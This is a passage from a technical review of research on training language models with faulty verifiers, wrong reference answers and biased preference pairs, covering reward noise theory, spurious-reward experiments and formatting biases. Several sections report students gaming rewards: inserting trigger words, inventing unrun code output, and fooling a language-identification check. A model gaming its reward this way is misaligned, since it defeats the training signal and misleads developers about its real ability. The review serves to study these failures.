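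Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that random errors keep constant rates, but the rates of systematic errors can change as the student learns to trigger or avoid them. Suppose a verifier accepts any output containing a certain word, and the student initially puts that word in 1 per cent of its wrong outputs. At first, $J$ is 0.99. Once the student uses the word every time, every output earns the reward, $J$ is zero and learning stops. If using the word also leads the student to worse methods, its accuracy can fall. The starting value of $J$ does not predict either outcome, and Gupta and Joshi report that there is not yet a theory of errors that a student can exploit under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors.

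### Artefacts in preference pairs

For preference pairs, the corresponding problem is an artefact, such as bullet points. Suppose one generator writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, and a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones use bullet points. How often could someone who knows only whether each answer uses bullet points correctly guess which one is marked chosen?

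If exactly one answer has bullet points, the guesser picks it, and otherwise tosses a coin. Let $A$ be the probability that only the chosen answer has them, $B$ the probability that only the rejected one does, and $C$ the probability that both do. Then $p_c = A + C$ and $p_r = B + C$, so $A - B = p_c - p_r$, and the guesser is right with probability

$$A + \tfrac12(1 - A - B) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(A - B) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r)$$

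If the rejected generator uses bullet points more often, the guesser picks the answer without them. In general, the guesser is therefore right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves this for generators that write independently of each other, but the argument here does not need that assumption, because the share of pairs in which both answers have bullet points cancels out.

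If 80 per cent of chosen answers and 30 per cent of rejected ones have bullet points, bullet points alone predict the label 75 per cent of the time. If the generators write independently, exactly one answer has bullet points in 62 per cent of pairs, and that answer is the chosen one in nine out of ten of those pairs. Three independent artefacts with the same rates together predict about 90 per cent of the labels.

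Collecting more pairs from the same two generators doesn't change these figures, because $p_c$ and $p_r$ are properties of the generators. A larger dataset helps when labels are wrong at random, because those errors tend to cancel. Here it only gives stronger evidence of the link between bullet points and the label.

From its first update, DPO starts to learn links between an answer's features and whether it was chosen. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified student that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. All pairs influence the first update equally, so it changes the weight on bullet points in proportion to $p_c - p_r$, the share of chosen answers with bullet points minus the share of rejected answers with them. Even unlimited data would not remove this difference. By the formula for fixed pairs, with $\beta = 1$, a student that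 used bullet points in half of its answers would come to use them in 90 per cent.

Equalising the two rates would not remove a second route, which Moya and colleagues identify and call leakage. A feature that varies with real differences in quality can acquire some of their predictive power, even if its average difference is zero. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes a method that cancels the average difference, but acknowledges that leakage remains. One way to counter both routes is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, with each version marked as chosen equally often. Across these ties, the feature has no average difference, and there is no difference in quality for it to vary with. The ties have no effect on a student that already gives both versions the same implicit reward.

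Dataset-wide rates can understate the bias. Suppose half of the prompts are mathematics problems, where the chosen generator uses bold headings in 70 per cent of answers and the rejected one in 10 per cent. The other half are requests for advice, where the rates are reversed. Both generators then use headings in 40 per cent of answers overall, so headings appear unrelated to the label. Within each kind of prompt, however, whether an answer has headings predicts its label 80 per cent of the time. A student can recognise a mathematics problem from the prompt, so it can learn to use headings there and avoid them when giving advice.

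### When pooling generators helps

Drawing the two answers from a larger pool of models can weaken the link. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that the guesser's accuracy then depends on the average of $p_c - p_r$ over all pairs, so positive and negative gaps offset each other. If the model that uses bullet points 80 per cent of the time supplies the chosen answer in only 60 per cent of its pairings with the model that uses them 30 per cent of the time, the average gap falls from 50 points to 10. Bullet points then predict the label only 55 per cent of the time.

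This works only if, within each kind of prompt, each model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. If one model always wins on mathematics and another always wins on advice, the student can learn a separate shortcut for each. The proof also assumes that the labeler responds only to real quality, and a judge that favors long answers violates that assumption. Pooling can't remove a trait that stronger models share. If stronger models generally write longer answers, the chosen answers will be longer on average however many generators the developer uses.

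### A biased teacher and unlimited data

More data does not remove a teacher's bias when the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions. *Residual-as-Teacher* proves this for regression, where the answers are numbers, and proposes using the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the teacher always underestimates by a fifth. A student trained to match the teacher learns 8, and more examples don't change that. Suppose instead that the student starts at 0 and the teacher estimates how far it falls short. The shortfall is 10, the teacher estimates 8, and the student moves up to 8. The shortfall is now 2, the teacher estimates 1.6, and the student reaches 9.6. The next round takes it to 9.92. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias now applies only to the remaining error, which shrinks each round. The procedure fails if the teacher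 can't detect some part of the error, because the student then receives no correction for that part.

The main theorem makes the comparison precise for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and deliberately flattens them. The teacher flattens too much, by a fixed amount, and the inputs it learns from may be distributed differently from those on which the student has to perform. The theorem constructs a class of problems in which the worst-case average squared errors satisfy

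$$\text{matching} \ge c_1 R^2, \qquad \text{residual correction} \le c_0 R^2\left(\frac{v}{nR^2}\right)^{\frac{2b}{2a+1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $v$ is the variance of the noise in their labels, $R$ limits the size of the true function, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The exponents $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly fine detail fades in the two sets of inputs. The bound on the left doesn't contain $n$. It holds for every amount of smoothing the student might use, so tuning the student can't remove the bias. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, eight times as many examples cut the bound on the right to a quarter. No method that uses the same data can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

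The theorem doesn't cover small neural networks, but in simulations with them, the matching student's error also levelled off while the corrected student's kept falling. A similar outcome for text is SPIN's fixed point, where the student reproduces the dataset's distribution of answers.

The correction requires source examples whose labels are right on average and a teacher that learns again from the student's errors in every round, so a file of stored answers is not enough. A developer who relies on the teacher because no trustworthy answers exist cannot measure those errors, so the negative half of the theorem matters more to them.

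### How two misleading teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. Their student sorts inputs into two classes and learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. The student can improve even when it is already more accurate than both teachers.

In their model, each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a classifier is a list of $d$ weights. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true ones. An angle of 0° means perfect accuracy and 90° means guessing, so classifiers that are 80, 70 and 60 per cent accurate lie at 36°, 54° and 72°. Scale every list of weights to length 1 and let $\theta^*$ be the true weights. Each teacher's weights then split into a correct part and an error at right angles to it:

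$$\theta_c = \alpha_c\theta^* + e_c, \qquad \theta_r = \alpha_r\theta^* + e_r$$

Here $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles, and $\alpha_c$ is larger because the chosen teacher is more accurate. The training loss raises the probability of the chosen teacher's label and lowers that of the rejected teacher's. On average, it moves the student in the direction

$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

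The first part always points towards the truth, however poor both teachers are, and any error they share drops out of the second. Write the student's own weights as $\alpha_0\theta^* + e_0$. Training initially improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. The right side, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, is large when the chosen teacher's distinctive errors resemble the student's. This is rare when $d$ is large and the teachers' errors point in random directions. For a student that is 80 per cent accurate and teachers that are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, the left side is 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.013 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least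 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

The theorem predicts improvement only for a limited amount of training, and the update rule shows why. If the errors of all three models are unrelated, the student in the example peaks at about 80.2 per cent. With further training, its original weights matter less, and it ends up pointing along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, which is only 57 per cent accurate, worse than either teacher. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of the error cancels, and the student reaches 85 per cent with unlimited training. Models from one family probably share many mistakes, so pairing them should work better than the theorem's random teachers would suggest.

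### Where the two results part

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they describe different training signals.

| | Matching a biased teacher | Preferring one teacher to a weaker one |
|---|---|---|
| What the student learns from | The teacher's predictions | The difference between two teachers' labels |
| Assumption about the teachers | A fixed bias that more data does not reduce | The chosen teacher is more accurate, and its distinctive errors do not resemble the student's too closely |
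| Amount of training | Until the student fits the predictions as well as it can | A limited number of steps |
| Effect of a mistake both teachers make | Not applicable, since there is one teacher | It cancels |
| Prediction | A lasting error in the worst case | An improvement, with high probability |

Training against a wrong answer key is a form of matching, except that GRPO reinforces only answers the student sometimes writes. Preference pairs benefit from cancellation, but it removes only what the two generators have in common. A difference in style between them remains in $e_c - e_r$, as it does in $p_c - p_r$.

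The result on artefacts casts doubt on the assumption that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Language models learn from similar text and often from one another's answers, so the student may already have the chosen generator's habits. If the student's answers are already too long and the chosen generator writes longer answers than the rejected one, the preference data reinforces that fault. The right side of the theorem's condition then grows and can exceed the useful signal.

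The theorem still holds when some individual labels are wrong, provided the chosen teacher is right more often on average. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that training a student to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning to a 3-billion-parameter model's improved it about as much as training on pairs checked by a verifier. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), exact matching with correct answers could separate only 18 to 24 per cent of pairs, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. Among the pairs it could separate, the size rule, which prefers the larger model's answer, had picked the right one in about two-thirds of the reasoning pairs and 85 to 89 per cent of the agentic pairs.

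But a student can get worse even when one of the two models is more accurate on average than the other. In the same paper, pairs from two search models of one family, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, lowered an 8-billion-parameter student's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two models had adapted differently because they had trained on tasks of different difficulty. That would leave many errors that don't cancel. A developer can't check the theorem's condition before training, because it contains the true weights.

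## Experiments that train on wrong reference answers

Theory predicts that a wrong reference answer will mislead a student model that sometimes gives that same answer. The first experiments to corrupt rewards on purpose, in 2025, seemed to contradict this, because students improved almost as much with bad rewards as with good ones. In later experiments, corrupted rewards did substantial harm. Differences in the errors introduced and the students trained explain much of the disagreement.

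### Rewards reversed at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with correct answer keys. They reversed every reward on randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40 per cent of questions reversed, the student's best score on MATH-500 was 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent for a student with accurate rewards. Training failed when 50 per cent of questions were reversed.

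The theory of random errors predicts roughly this. Reversing 40 per cent of questions makes both error rates 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2, which is still positive. At 50 per cent, $J$ is zero and the rewards carry no information.

The test was also mild, because it gave the student little chance to learn any particular mistake. Reversed questions reward every wrong answer equally, not just the one that matches a wrong key. The published results cover 150 updates on 128 problems each, about a third of the dataset, so few questions can have come up twice.

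Lv and colleagues think training still worked because even solutions with wrong answers contain useful reasoning. To test this, they ignored the answers and gave the student a small reward each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.21 per cent, then fell because the student kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

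Other students tolerated fewer reversals. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of 58 studies reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of questions were reversed. $J$ was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the Qwen run that succeeded, so $J$ alone can't predict the outcome. Lv and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that already reason well.

The effect of errors depends on their kind as well as on the student. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, a student trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8. With $J$ at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

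Lv and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, using a reward model in place of an answer key. Raising the reward model's accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent gave the student only a 4 per cent net advantage in head-to-head comparisons. The student did much worse with a 65 per cent accurate reward model.

### Rewarding the student's favourite mistakes

A month later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on labels that were meant to be wrong on every question. Their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. They had it answer each training problem 64 times and took its most common answer as the label. For one run, they kept only the problems where this label disagreed with the dataset's answer, and rewarded the student for giving that label as its answer. The table compares that run with four others. The untrained student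 scored 49.4 per cent.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The dataset's answer | 29.1 |
| The student's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| The student's most common answer, only where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The third row should be close to the worst case, because the student starts out more likely to give the wrong reference answer than the right answer. The theorem about correctly labelled problems outweighing wrong labels requires the opposite, so it doesn't apply here. Yet the student gained nearly as much as it did from the dataset's answers.

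Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why training on wrong labels can still help. Many of the wrong labels may be close to the correct answer, so matching them would reward largely correct reasoning. An output must also end in a recognisable answer to match any label, so even a wrong label teaches the student to give one.

Shao and colleagues trace the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, which neither reason explains, to GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Random rewards favour no output on average, but the limit cuts off some changes more than others, and on balance this strengthens the student's existing tendencies. When they removed the limit, the student no longer improved reliably.

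Even before training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 solutions contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, far more often than those in plain language. Under every faulty reward, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90 per cent or more. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without training by making the model open each response with a sentence announcing Python, which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

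Code isn't the whole explanation. In another run, the student earned the reward for matching a wrong label only if its solution contained no code. It still did as well on MATH-500, though it gained less on harder tests. The general point about existing habits still fits the results for other models, since Llama and OLMo students, which lacked the useful coding habit, mostly stayed flat or got worse under the faulty rewards.

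### What the Qwen scores measured

The faulty rewards also looked more effective on an older test. On AIME 2024, wrong labels raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true labels. On AIME 2025, whose questions date from after the models' training data, the faulty rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true labels had a clear advantage.

A likely reason is that the model had already seen the older questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), as summarised by Gupta and Joshi, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.60 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.80 per cent. On a test with questions the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains from spurious rewards to recall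 of memorised answers.

Researchers still dispute the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the student's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence of gains outside the Qwen family and regard the question as open.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a claim of better reasoning means little unless the trained model beats the untrained model with a better prompt. Lv and colleagues' student started at about 5 per cent on MATH-500, but Shao and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 41.6 per cent. Much of the rise from 5 to 72 per cent therefore probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, which a student can do under almost any reward.

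A developer deciding whether to correct an answer key can learn more by comparing students trained on the faulty key with students trained on the corrected one than by measuring gains over an untrained model, which can hide how much the errors hurt training. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that even large gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

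### Checking whether the wrong labels were wrong

Zhu and Kang checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels from Shao and colleagues' dataset and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases the label was the recorded answer in a different form, which the comparison program had failed to recognise. Students trained on these labels were therefore sometimes rewarded for correct answers.

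To remove these labels, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program compared each supposedly wrong label with the list, and GPT-5 checked whether any label without a match was equivalent to a valid answer written in a different form. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-5's decisions by hand, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and ran it again. They found no mistakes in the final sample of 100, which puts GPT-5's error rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

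GPT-5 Pro can mistakenly list a wrong answer as valid, which makes the procedure discard a label that really was wrong. This does little harm here, because the dataset gets smaller but the remaining labels are no less wrong.

In all, Zhu and Kang discarded 16.4 per cent of the labels and kept 12,769 problems. That share is surprisingly low given the first sample. If only 16.4 per cent of the labels had been right, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more right ones only about once in a hundred draws. Some of the labels they kept may therefore be right, in which case the experiments that follow understate the harm.

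After GRPO training on the remaining wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after the same training on clean labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, a set of somewhat easier competition problems. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap on MATH-500 was 5.0 points.

The comparison with the boxed-answer reward changed even more. Shao and colleagues' wrong labels had beaten that reward by about ten points. After the clean-up, wrong labels did no better than rewarding any boxed answer, and did up to 5.6 points worse on some tests. This is good evidence that the correct labels hidden in the earlier dataset had improved the earlier results.

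A developer is unlikely to use an answer key that is entirely wrong, so the results for partly wrong keys matter more in practice. Zhu and Kang found that scores fell at every level of error they tried. The average loss across the tests grew steadily from 1.5 points when 10 per cent of labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

### How a student confirms its own mistakes

The student trained on wrong labels earned 149 per cent more reward during training than the one trained on clean labels. This is expected, because the wrong labels were the answers the student was already most likely to give. It could earn reward by repeating them and had little incentive to try others. Its outputs became less varied, and its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the student trained on clean labels. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

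The loss of variety shows when a model gets several attempts at each problem and succeeds if any attempt is right. The wrong-label student did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt, but up to 6.1 points worse with more. Training had made it more consistent but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

Random labels did the most damage. When each label was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the student ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The student should rarely match such a label, but GRPO gives a rare match a large advantage, about 3.9 if one output in a group of 16 matches. A solution that reaches an arbitrary number will usually be bad, so the student is probably learning from its worst outputs.

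### Mistakes the student can and cannot make

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* compares two kinds of wrong answer, each used to replace some of the reference answers to 800 mathematics problems. Inactive labels were strings that the student would almost never write, and active labels were wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of other subjects. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics tests and 27.7 on the others.

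| Share of labels wrong | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

With 90 per cent of labels wrong, only 80 problems had the right answer. Those 80 were enough to raise the student's mathematics score by more than 11 points when the student could not produce the wrong labels itself, but its score fell below the starting level when it could.

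In the middle of the range, active and inactive labels do similar damage in mathematics, and the difference appears mainly in other subjects. A developer who tested the student only on mathematics could miss most of that difference. At 10 per cent, however, active labels lowered mathematics scores by 6.3 points more than inactive ones did. The experiment is harsher than training on a stored answer key, because the researchers kept replacing the active labels with the student's latest mistakes. A teacher's wrong answer in a stored key stays the same, and the student may stop giving it.

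### Why some students tolerate more

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found less harm than Zhu and Kang from a similar kind of error. They replaced correct labels with the student's most common wrong answer, in training sets of up to 2,048 problems. With up to 30 per cent of labels wrong, most students did about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of labels wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did a Qwen model on problems about graphs and grids.

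The difference from Zhu and Kang's result has several likely causes. Rahman and colleagues used only problems that the student solved at least once in 16 attempts. The student's most common wrong answer to such a problem may be much rarer than the right one. In Zhu and Kang's data, the wrong label was the student's most common answer overall. This difference is crucial under the theory because correctly labelled problems can protect the student only where the right answer is more common than the wrong one before training.

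A student also needs few correct labels to improve. In another of Rahman and colleagues' experiments, eight correctly labelled problems were enough to raise a small Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 score by about 30 points. A set of 2,048 problems with 70 per cent of its labels wrong still has more than 600 correct ones. Rahman and colleagues' findings and Zhu and Kang's can both be true of the same model, because the former chiefly concern whether a student still improves, and the latter how far it falls short of a student trained on clean labels.

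To explain why Llama did worse, Rahman and colleagues checked whether the reasoning in each solution supported its final answer. Llama's reasoning often didn't, even when the answer was right. Its training reward was also nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers, false ones as easily as true ones. Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain its worse results.

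To give a Llama model what it lacked, they then trained a 3-billion-parameter version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by SFT on about 43,500 problems with full reasoning. The model then improved substantially even when trained with 70 per cent of labels wrong. With the SFT alone, it did not improve meaningfully at that error rate. How well a student model tolerates wrong reference answers therefore depends heavily on its earlier training.

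### Human mistakes in database queries

The researchers created all of these errors themselves. Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made by accident in text-to-SQL, a task where the model receives a question about a database and writes a query in SQL, a standard database language. The model earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the stored query.

Researchers drew 600 random examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset. One researcher proposed a correction wherever the stored query seemed wrong, another checked it, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62 per cent. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and on the corrected version of the same examples.

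Every model scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher with the corrected labels. Zhu and Kang measured this on a test set that had also been corrected, because about a third of its examples had contained errors. The experiment shows that unplanned mistakes can do as much damage as artificial ones, and that they can harm even very large students. But 62 per cent is a high error rate, and the result doesn't show how much harm a few per cent of wrong queries would do.

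### Errors that pay on every question

Verifier errors that reward the same habit on every question can do far more harm than a wrong reference answer, which normally rewards a mistake on only one. Egashira and colleagues studied such errors with long decimal sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the correct answer. They built one faulty verifier that accepted any output containing the word "Certainly" and another that accepted any output containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, a student trained with an accurate verifier reached 85.6 per cent accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent when the trigger was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6 per cent when it was "python".

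With "Certainly", the students opened politely and then did the sum properly, but they stopped improving once they always opened that way. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and invented the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage an output $y$ would have under a perfect verifier, so $C(t)$ is the average of that advantage over outputs that contain the trigger. It is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the others, and negative if they are wrong more often. The researchers repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Phrases with a positive value tended to make accuracy level off. Phrases with a negative value led to collapse if the student already used them often, and faded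 away if it rarely used them.

Whether a faulty reward helps or ruins a student model depends on the model as well as on the word being rewarded. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any solution that contained "python". Qwen2.5-Math models got better at mathematics under this reward because their solutions were more often correct when they included code.

Egashira and colleagues also compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, apparently because it trained the student to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

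False negatives were much less harmful, even when extreme. When one verifier rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen student switched to Chinese and kept improving. An OLMo student learned to fool the language-identification program by repeating certain English words.

### Why the results differ

Gupta and Joshi's survey explains most of the apparent conflict by whether the student can learn to trigger the error. The student can't trigger random errors, so they mostly slow learning, although the delay can become a permanent loss if the training budget is limited. False positives lead to stagnation or collapse when the student can trigger them at will. Errors that depend on the question but that the student can't trigger usually lower accuracy somewhat or do little harm. In one study of programming tasks, tests that passed some faulty programs inflated the training reward by 8.37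 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. Language models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers, and students can learn to exploit this.

Gupta and Joshi classify Zhu and Kang's wrong labels as errors that students can't exploit. No single strategy earns the reward on every question, but the student did earn much more reward by repeating its most common mistakes, so the line between exploitable and unexploitable errors is less sharp than the classification suggests.

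A teacher's consistent misconception, such as ignoring the overlap in every counting problem, would fall near that boundary. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a student that often makes this mistake would end up making it on nearly all such problems. A student that rarely makes it might stop entirely, provided that correct answer keys to other problems reward more careful counting.

The evidence for the survey's explanation comes from a narrow set of student models. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and the Qwen family's results on older mathematics tests are open to doubt.

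### Whose mistakes the experiments used

Most of these experiments don't use a stronger model's mistakes. The student itself produced the wrong answers in the experiments by Shao, by Zhu and Kang, and by Rahman, and in the comparison of active and inactive labels. Lv reversed rewards at random, Egashira invented rules, and people wrote the faulty database queries. Gupta and Joshi's table lists 16 training studies with verifier errors, and only Zhu and Kang's is about wrong reference answers.

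A frontier teacher's errors could be less harmful than the student's own because they are likely to fall on hard problems. A weak student seldom gives either the right answer or the teacher's wrong one on these problems, so the wrong labels mostly waste computation. The teacher's errors could be more harmful if it repeats a faulty method across many problems and the student already tends to use the same method.

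Two experiments with real teachers only partly show how wrong reference answers affect students. Kumar and colleagues' speech students repeated some of the teacher's wrong words under GRPO. Shen and colleagues did not train a student on a corrected copy of GPT-4's arithmetic answers, so it is unknown how much the mistakes harmed training.

The design of Zhu and Kang's database experiment would measure the harm from training on a frontier model's wrong answers. A developer could collect the model's answers to problems with trusted solutions, then train one student on the original answers and another on a corrected copy, keeping everything else the same. Sorting the wrong answers by how often the student gave them before this training would also show whether the harm comes mainly from mistakes that student and teacher share.

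## Experiments on biases carried by preference pairs

A preference pair can reward any difference between two texts, whereas an answer key rewards only the final answer. The student can then exaggerate that difference well beyond what appears in either text. Geng and colleagues showed this with bold headings, which are easy to count. They prepared answers with different numbers of headings and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on them. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

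| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

After DPO training to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the student turned nearly every word into a heading, even though it already wrote more than three headings before training. Reversing the labels almost eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed very little, so the effect came from the difference in headings within each pair, not from DPO itself.

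The formula for fixed pairs doesn't predict a jump to 81. Here its ratio $p_c/p_r$ is infinite for answers with three headings, zero for answers with two, and undefined for any other number, because neither generator writes such answers. A student that followed the formula would write three headings every time. The real student learned a more general rule, roughly that more headings are better, and the data put no limit on the number. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so few habits are likely to grow this much.

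Very few pairs are enough to give a reward model a bias towards a format. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose two answers differed only in format, with the formatted answer marked as chosen. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further pairs of this kind for each format. A model with no format bias would favour the formatted answer half the time.

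| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold answer favoured | List answer favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14 per cent is at most about 100 pairs, and 0.70 per cent is at most about 500. The deletions made the bias easier to instil, because no remaining pair had a formatted answer as the rejected one. Instilling a bias would probably take more pairs in a dataset where both chosen and rejected answers contain formatting.

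The reward model slightly favoured bold text even when trained without biased pairs. It had seen no bold text in the preference data, so it must have acquired this tendency from the earlier training of the underlying Llama model. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to label a student's own answers for DPO, the student wrote more bold text and more lists with every reward model, including the one trained on the cleaned data. Judges can supply biased pairs without anyone intending it. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5 per cent of the time.

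### A stronger model's answers over the student's own

Pairs that are easy to tell apart by their style may do more serious damage than adding surplus headings. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues compared ways of building pairs for six students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All six had already been through SFT on a mixture of general and safety data. Within each experiment, the 10,000 prompts stayed the same and only the source of the answers changed.

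Three of the methods always used the student's own answer as the rejected one. The preferred answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from the original dataset, where people had preferred it. In the other methods, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers, which came from the student alone, from six models of similar size, or from eleven models including GPT-4o. The baseline was the original dataset with its human labels.

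On general prompts from UltraFeedback, each student's average score over five standard benchmarks varied by no more than two points between methods. But one Mistral student's scores on individual benchmarks changed in opposite directions. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, it scored 37 per cent on MMLU, compared with 47 after training on the original pairs, but 50 instead of 39 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

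Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for six of the seven methods.

| Student | GPT-4o over own | Larger model over own | Dataset's chosen over own | Original pairs | Best over worst of 11 models | Best over worst of own |
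|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 47 | 51 | 22 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 50 | 64 | 27 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 33 | 31 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 62 | 56 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66 | 69 | 69 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 | 68 | 68 | 41 | 39 | 29 |

When the student's answers were the rejected ones, the dataset's own chosen answers did about as badly as GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's answers were not especially harmful to learn from. The damage came from the pairing, since keeping the chosen answers in the original pairs and replacing only the rejected ones with the student's own raised the attack success rate by 27 to 37 points for every student.

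Wang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. A student that can recognise GPT-4o's writing can lower the training loss without learning anything about safety. When GPT-4o's answers were chosen over the student's, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while with pairs of the student's own answers it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected answers close to 0, but on the student's own pairs the scores overlapped.

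Across all the students and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier could separate the answers moderately well. Pairs it could barely separate were less effective, probably because they contained too little information about safety or had contradictory labels.

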